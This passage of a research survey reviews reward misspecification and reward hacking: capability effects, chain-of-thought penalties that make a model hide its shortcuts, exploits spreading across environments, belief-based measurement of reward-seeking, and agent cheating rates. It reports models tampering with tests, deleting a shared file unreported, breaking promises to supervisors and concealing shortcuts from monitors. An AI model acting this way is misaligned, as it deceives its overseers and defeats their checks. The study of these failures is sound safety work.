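Here a is the highest chance, averaged over the worlds the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The safety threshold is v, and w is roughly the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between a coin with probability v of landing heads and one with probability w. The factor 1/a appears because the outcomes a developer has approved may be unreachable, so the proxy must also identify many alternatives.

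If v is 0.5 and w is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. That is fewer than the 15 million pairs in the largest public preference dataset described earlier. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be vastly larger. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the amount of data would be impractical.

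Its assumptions are also strong. The most doubtful is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas real reward models learn from similarities between outputs. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a value. They argue that the requirement stays large if the outcomes in a group tend to be all reachable or all unreachable. But some broad groups, such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now", are probably reachable in almost any world. If a is close to 1, the minimum in the example falls from 4 million bits to about 4.

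The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed objective. Developers revise their rewards, and the models they deploy usually have frozen parameters and may not be maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave both cases to future work. A trained language model is also not much like an untrained network, so the safety of random behaviour is little evidence about how safe today's training is at its start. The theorem is a reasonable argument against giving an extremely capable optimizer one permanent objective, but it is weak evidence about the risk from current systems.

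### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effect of capability directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

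For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less intended reward. In four of those cases, behaviour also changed suddenly as the networks grew. One traffic task was meant to shorten the average commute, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the others. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp instead. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never reached its destination. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this change.

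Pan and colleagues also could not reliably detect the change by comparing a policy's actions with a trusted policy's actions. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Larger networks did not cause this harm with the other four proxies. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the intended reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, which increased both rewards. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe.

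Different ways of increasing capability can also have different effects. With another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually did. In the gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, policy size made little difference to overoptimization.

Recent tests of language models are just as mixed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put loopholes into text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, so that a program could detect when a model used one. They made three games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Exploitation rose with difficulty for most of the five models and in most games. Each combination had only 10 runs, so the individual figures are imprecise. Telling the models not to cheat reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate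 it.

When the researchers compared 12 models on 21 games, however, the more capable ones weren't consistently worse:

| Model | Runs with an exploit | Games won without exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.3, which could easily be chance in such a small group. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

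Capability may have two opposing effects, which would reconcile these results. A stronger agent can find more loopholes, but it can also do more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from exploiting loopholes. If developers respond by setting harder tasks, the agent can do fewer of them honestly but is still better at finding loopholes.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Attempts to prevent exploitation can also introduce a flaw. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning.

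During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

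The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but a model could also avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. More training problems would have given it more practice at both avoiding shortcuts and hiding them. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run, though, and it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a larger model. Developers who read a model's reasoning to catch exploitation would see fewer signs of it just as it was becoming more common.

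### Optimizing less

If a flaw does more damage under stronger optimization, developers can limit the optimization. Marklund and colleagues support this with a modest result they call Goldilocks' Law. They prove that, under a mild condition, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some limited strength of optimization do better than acting without any information. The proof doesn't specify that strength.

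Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for stopping early. The developer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the intended reward, then stops optimizing when the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum possible rate.

In the example with facts and filler, the steepest rate is √2 (about 1.41) and the angle is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. Once the facts run out, the rate drops to 1 and the rule stops training at exactly the right point. But a developer who believed the angle was at most 40 degrees would use a threshold of 0.91 and keep training the model to add filler.

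With a correct bound on the angle, the rule prevented every fall in the intended reward in the experiments. It also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any intended reward within the angle could start to fall. Estimating the angle requires an independent way to judge outcomes, such as an expert. If the expert shares the evaluator's bias, the estimate will be too small.

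A more common approach is a KL penalty, but heavy-tailed errors can defeat it, as the section on random error explained.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that suggests a different penalty. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the intended reward on the starting policy's behavior, and optimization counts as hacking only if it leaves the policy worse than it began. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Pan and colleagues found exploitation even where the proxy and intended reward were strongly correlated, so the correlation has to be combined with a limit on how far the policy moves from its starting point.

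The right limit follows from a short calculation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations across the starting policy's outputs, and let r be their correlation. The proxy is then r times the intended reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise the average of that error by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Here χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, is the average squared ratio of new to old probability over the starting policy's outputs, minus 1. So:

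gain in intended reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations, which requires a χ² of at least 4. With r = 0.9, the intended reward must have risen too if χ² is below about 21. With r = 0.5, a rise is guaranteed only if χ² is between 4 and about 5.3.

Chi-squared divergence also detects the heavy-tailed case that KL divergence misses. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent adds very little KL divergence but gives a χ² of about 100,000. The correlation r is again the weak point, because a developer has to estimate it from judgements of ordinary outputs. If raters reward invented citations, a proxy that also rewards them would look better correlated with the true reward than it is.

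Skalse and colleagues suggest considering methods that don't maximize a reward, including *quantilizers*. A quantilizer draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of the starting policy's outputs, say the top 1 percent. No output can become more than 100 times as likely, so a harmful output that appeared once in a million times would now appear at most once in 10,000. This protects well against rare disasters but much less against a common fault such as flattery, which might already appear in a tenth of the starting policy's outputs and could fill the whole top 1 percent.

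The kind of error determines how far a developer can safely relax these limits. Aouad and colleagues' rule that more comparisons justify a larger KL budget assumes that the labels reflect the intended reward, apart from random noise. If the raters share a bias, a larger budget only gives the policy more room to exploit it.

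## Training agents in many environments

In most of the experiments so far, each policy was trained on a single task, so it could exploit the same flaw in the proxy in every episode. Developers now train agents on large collections of tasks. Each task has its own *environment*, made up of the files, tools and rules the agent works with and a grader that scores the result. This variety might keep an agent from relying on any one loophole, or it might teach the agent to look for loopholes in every task.

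### Two predictions

The optimistic prediction is that an agent trained in more varied environments will be less likely to learn exploits that work in only a few of them. Suppose an agent trains in 100 environments, and one of them passes any program that exits before the tests run. An agent that always exits early would earn full reward in that environment and none in the other 99, while an agent that learns to write working programs would earn reward in almost all of them.

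This assumes that most graders are right, that their flaws have little in common, and that the agent can't tell which environment has which flaw. If it can tell, it can exit early in the environment where the grader rewards that and work honestly in the rest. Variety would then stop the trick from spreading to other environments but wouldn't remove it.

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training on many tasks could instead teach a capable model to work out what earns reward on each one. Suppose 20 of the 100 graders are flawed, each in a different way. An agent that always does the intended task might earn a full point in 80 environments and half a point in the other 20, for a total of 90. An agent that works out what each grader rewards, and supplies it, earns 100. An agent that uses the same trick everywhere scores far below both, because the trick exploits only one grader's flaw. Adding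 environments with the same share of flawed graders leaves the ratio of 90 to 100 unchanged, but makes it harder to memorize each flaw separately.

Cotra's argument also depends on premises that could be false. Graders have to be wrong often enough for the difference to matter. The agent has to be able to infer what they reward, perhaps from the files, the wording of the task or its general knowledge of how companies train models. And it has to learn this strategy before it learns a narrower one that works well enough to stick.

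Correcting the graders removes this strategy's advantage but doesn't penalize it. With 100 perfect graders, both agents earn 100. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, makes this point. The usual fix for a shortcut is to add cases where it fails, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. But a model that aims for the grader's approval, and predicts it correctly, earns full reward in every environment anyone could add.

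The predictions differ on how the agent will behave after training. If loopholes dilute, an agent that has learned to exploit some graders would behave normally when a grader has an unfamiliar kind of flaw. If Cotra is right, the agent would exploit new kinds of flaw too. It would also change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, even if that means going against its users or developers.

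### Exploits that carry over to new tasks

In 2024, researchers tested whether reward exploitation carries over to new tasks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained the model on four sets that rewarded common faults, such as agreeing with the user's opinions. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five responses per question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. The other four sets offered different and more serious ways to exploit the reward. After training, the model exploited the reward on those sets 2.6 times as often on average, though the rate rose by only 1 percentage point on one set and by 19 on another. The model also reasoned more often about what the user believed and how it would be evaluated, which is the kind of general strategy Cotra described.

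Every question in that training run was exploitable, so it was a poor test of dilution. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on written examples from both exploitable questions and ones where the honest answer earned the most. Exploitation on new sets still rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0. But the questions were easy, and the researchers were unsure how much this kind of generalization would matter in practice, especially for larger models.

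*Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-source research group EleutherAI, describes a larger test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the data that the grader uses to compute the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25 percent, while Qwen used fewer than 5 percent. The two models had therefore become about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become inclined to use them unprompted.

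EleutherAI first tried to produce exploitation through reinforcement learning, and mostly failed. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. In a separate experiment, every problem had a loophole that let the model define its own version of the function that ran the tests. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it did so on 79 percent of new problems, even though the researchers had changed the function's name.

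The dilution argument predicts roughly this contrast, since a loophole shared by every problem is much easier to learn than one of 26. However, the models, problems and exploit difficulty also differed. EleutherAI also tried several mixtures of exploit types, and none made much difference.

Exploitation can also spread between tasks without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams that shared a record of their submissions. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen only an empty record. Labelling a cheat as rejected helped little, and most agents still copied it. A model trained in well-built environments could therefore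 pick up an exploit after release from what it reads while working.

These results are evidence against the strongest version of dilution, in which an agent uses each exploit only in the environment where it learned it. They don't show whether variety helps or hurts overall, because none of the studies compared training on, say, 10 environments with training on 1,000 while keeping the share of flawed graders the same.

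### Training on correct outputs

A developer might hope to avoid all this by making sure that training only ever reinforces honest solutions. An experiment from 2025 shows that this isn't always enough. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so the only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one. They then did the following:

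1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It did so in 28 percent of its responses.
2. They drew ten responses per problem and kept only honest solutions, which they checked with another model and partly by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples but removed the instruction from the prompts.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

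The trained model wrote special cases significantly more often than before training. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the rate fell, as expected from training on honest answers.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before each solution. In about half of the examples the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in 32 percent it included an intention to pass them, although the code that followed was honest. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the code, and on new problems it sometimes led the model to write a special case for the tests. The researchers didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have been the obvious way to check this explanation.

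The effect also depended on the model. The same examples made GPT-4o exploit the tests more, but they reduced exploitation in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already exploited the tests often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more exploitation than keeping it. Few developers would set out to collect data this way, and the researchers thought the mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models exploit their graders today.

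The Qwen3-4B experiment is a more natural example. In one version, the researchers used a perfect detector to discard every response that passed only because it had replaced the tests. The trained model still exploited the loophole on 0.9 percent of problems, up from roughly zero. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the habit kept growing. When the researchers penalized exploits instead of discarding them, the rate stayed at about zero.

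In both experiments the reward scored the final answer correctly, so more problems and more accurate verdicts would have reinforced the same habits. A signal about how the model reached the answer helps, but developers have to be careful about where they get it. In Google's training run, the penalty that reached the model's reasoning made shortcuts harder to see and apparently more common.

### Wider misbehaviour and later repairs

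Exploitation might also spread to behaviour unrelated to graders. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training. According to Højmark and colleagues, it is one of two studies showing that training on overt exploits makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest this happens because the model comes to treat winning the grader's approval and doing the task as separate goals.

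One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Using the exploit then conflicts less with the developer's instructions, so training is less likely to teach the model to defy instructions. Later work found that the misbehaviour can still return in some contexts.

Teaching the model in advance that exploitation is harmless doesn't seem to work as a substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then training it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and exploitable graders. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

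In a preliminary Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it. The documents contained no demonstrations. In the largest model, the first kind raised the exploitation rate from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent.

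A smaller model then received several kinds of realistic further training, including reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The worst effects disappeared almost entirely. The model no longer overwrote the tests in Python tasks, and deception in its responses returned to normal, although in one version deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Milder effects often remained, such as a slightly higher rate of exploitation and, in some versions, more political flattery.

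Another of their experiments suggests that a low rate of reward-seeking can hide a remaining tendency toward it. After training on examples of helpful answers, the models showed very little reward-seeking, whichever documents they had started with. But when the researchers then trained them in a simple environment that rewarded exploitation, the models that had started with documents about reward hacking became much more reward-seeking than the others.

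These models started from descriptions of exploitation and hadn't been rewarded for it extensively, so they might have been easier to repair than models trained for a long time with flawed graders.

### Measuring reward-seeking

When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows its grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developers. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned the models on artificial news articles, memos, papers and other documents, a method Hu and colleagues also used to change their models' beliefs. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not have believed it or might have realized that it was in a test.

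For a harmless choice in Python, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a *comprehension* or with a loop, the method works like this:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours comprehensions and users favour loops.
2. Fine-tune another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.
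4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to describe opposing preferences because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that switched to comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

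The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had a weaker effect than the training of the other two versions.

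They then measured four checkpoints from a long run of reinforcement learning that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The documents described the preferences of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of the six possible pairs of parties, three style choices and both directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other three parties rose during training. Preferences among those three changed little.

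Style choices are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test for honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
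|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so that belief didn't make it less honest. It became more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which an agent was under pressure to falsify a report, had similar results.

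The clearest evidence that exploiting one kind of flaw can produce general reward-seeking comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained on coding tasks. Both learned to edit the files containing the tests. The documents never mentioned this exploit, yet the models followed the grader's supposed preference for comprehensions or loops more than the original models did. The average difference in favour of that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model, as it did in EleutherAI's tests.

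### What the o3 results can and can't support

Better learning of the documents by later checkpoints probably doesn't explain the results, because it should also have widened the differences between users, leadership and European law, and those hardly changed. The researchers examined several other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and judged that none accounted for the results.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. Fine-tuning on millions of words of fiction may have changed the models in other ways. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small difference on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't come to believe the documents. *Shallow Beliefs* reports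 a failure that adds to this worry. The worry applies mainly to results that suggest a model isn't reward-seeking, though, since beliefs too weak to affect behaviour couldn't have produced a gap of 78 points.

The o3 results fit Cotra's prediction that more training against graders produces more attention to graders. They don't show that variety was the cause, because the later checkpoints had received more training than the earlier ones, and a long run on a single task might have had the same effect. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the results don't show how reward-seeking the released o3 was.

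Højmark and colleagues expect safety training to be less effective on a reward-seeking model, because the model may only learn that graders now reward honesty in certain situations. They cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which training against deceptive behaviour generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. If that is right, a wider range of safety tests would help by teaching the model what graders want in more situations, but it might not change the model's behaviour where it expects no grader.

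### Do low cheating rates show better aims?

Some of the newest models rarely cheat in visible ways. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which lists how often 20 models cheated while working as agents on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

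| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The rates are averages over scenarios, so a model with a rate of 0.8 percent could cheat very rarely across all of them, or in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

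Another sign of improvement is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful actions such as circumventing controls or losing data. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR had detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI also concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

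A low rate of reward exploitation could mean that a model has learned to do what its users intend, or that it has learned what tests of this kind measure. In either case, the model would behave well in a test it recognizes, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some features of Gray Swan's test favour the more hopeful explanation. The company keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't have trained models on them directly. The scenarios also cover many kinds of misconduct, and a model that knew only a list of forbidden tricks would probably fail to recognize some of them. But keeping the scenarios private protects only against memorized answers, and a model trained in thousands of environments may still have a good general idea of what evaluators object to.

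Developers can also lower the measured rate of a particular failure by training against it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes having Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Claude found fixes for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities. Better scores on the benchmarks the training targeted are weak evidence that it improved the models' aims, though it may well have done so.

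Cheating rates also vary with the instructions a model receives. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, models cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. This shift suggests that the stricter instructions did not simply remove the models' tendency to cheat.

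Asking the models about their cheating is not reliable either. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. Some described it as permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Such a misunderstanding would be a more innocent failure than reward-seeking, and clearer instructions or more varied examples of what counts as cheating might fix it.

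Evidence from models' internals suggests that at least some recent models track their graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward. The drop in reward shows that the model was using this information, though a model can be aware of its grader without seeking reward, just as an honest employee is aware of performance reviews.

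A more direct test would run cheating scenarios on pairs of copies of a released model that hold opposite beliefs about what graders reward. If both copies behaved equally well, and other checks showed that they had absorbed the beliefs, that would be much better evidence of good aims than a low cheating rate alone. This test could still fail with the most capable models. When Højmark and colleagues set a grader's preference against users' wishes for GPT-5.5, in one example the model recognized the conflict as a test and sided with the users.
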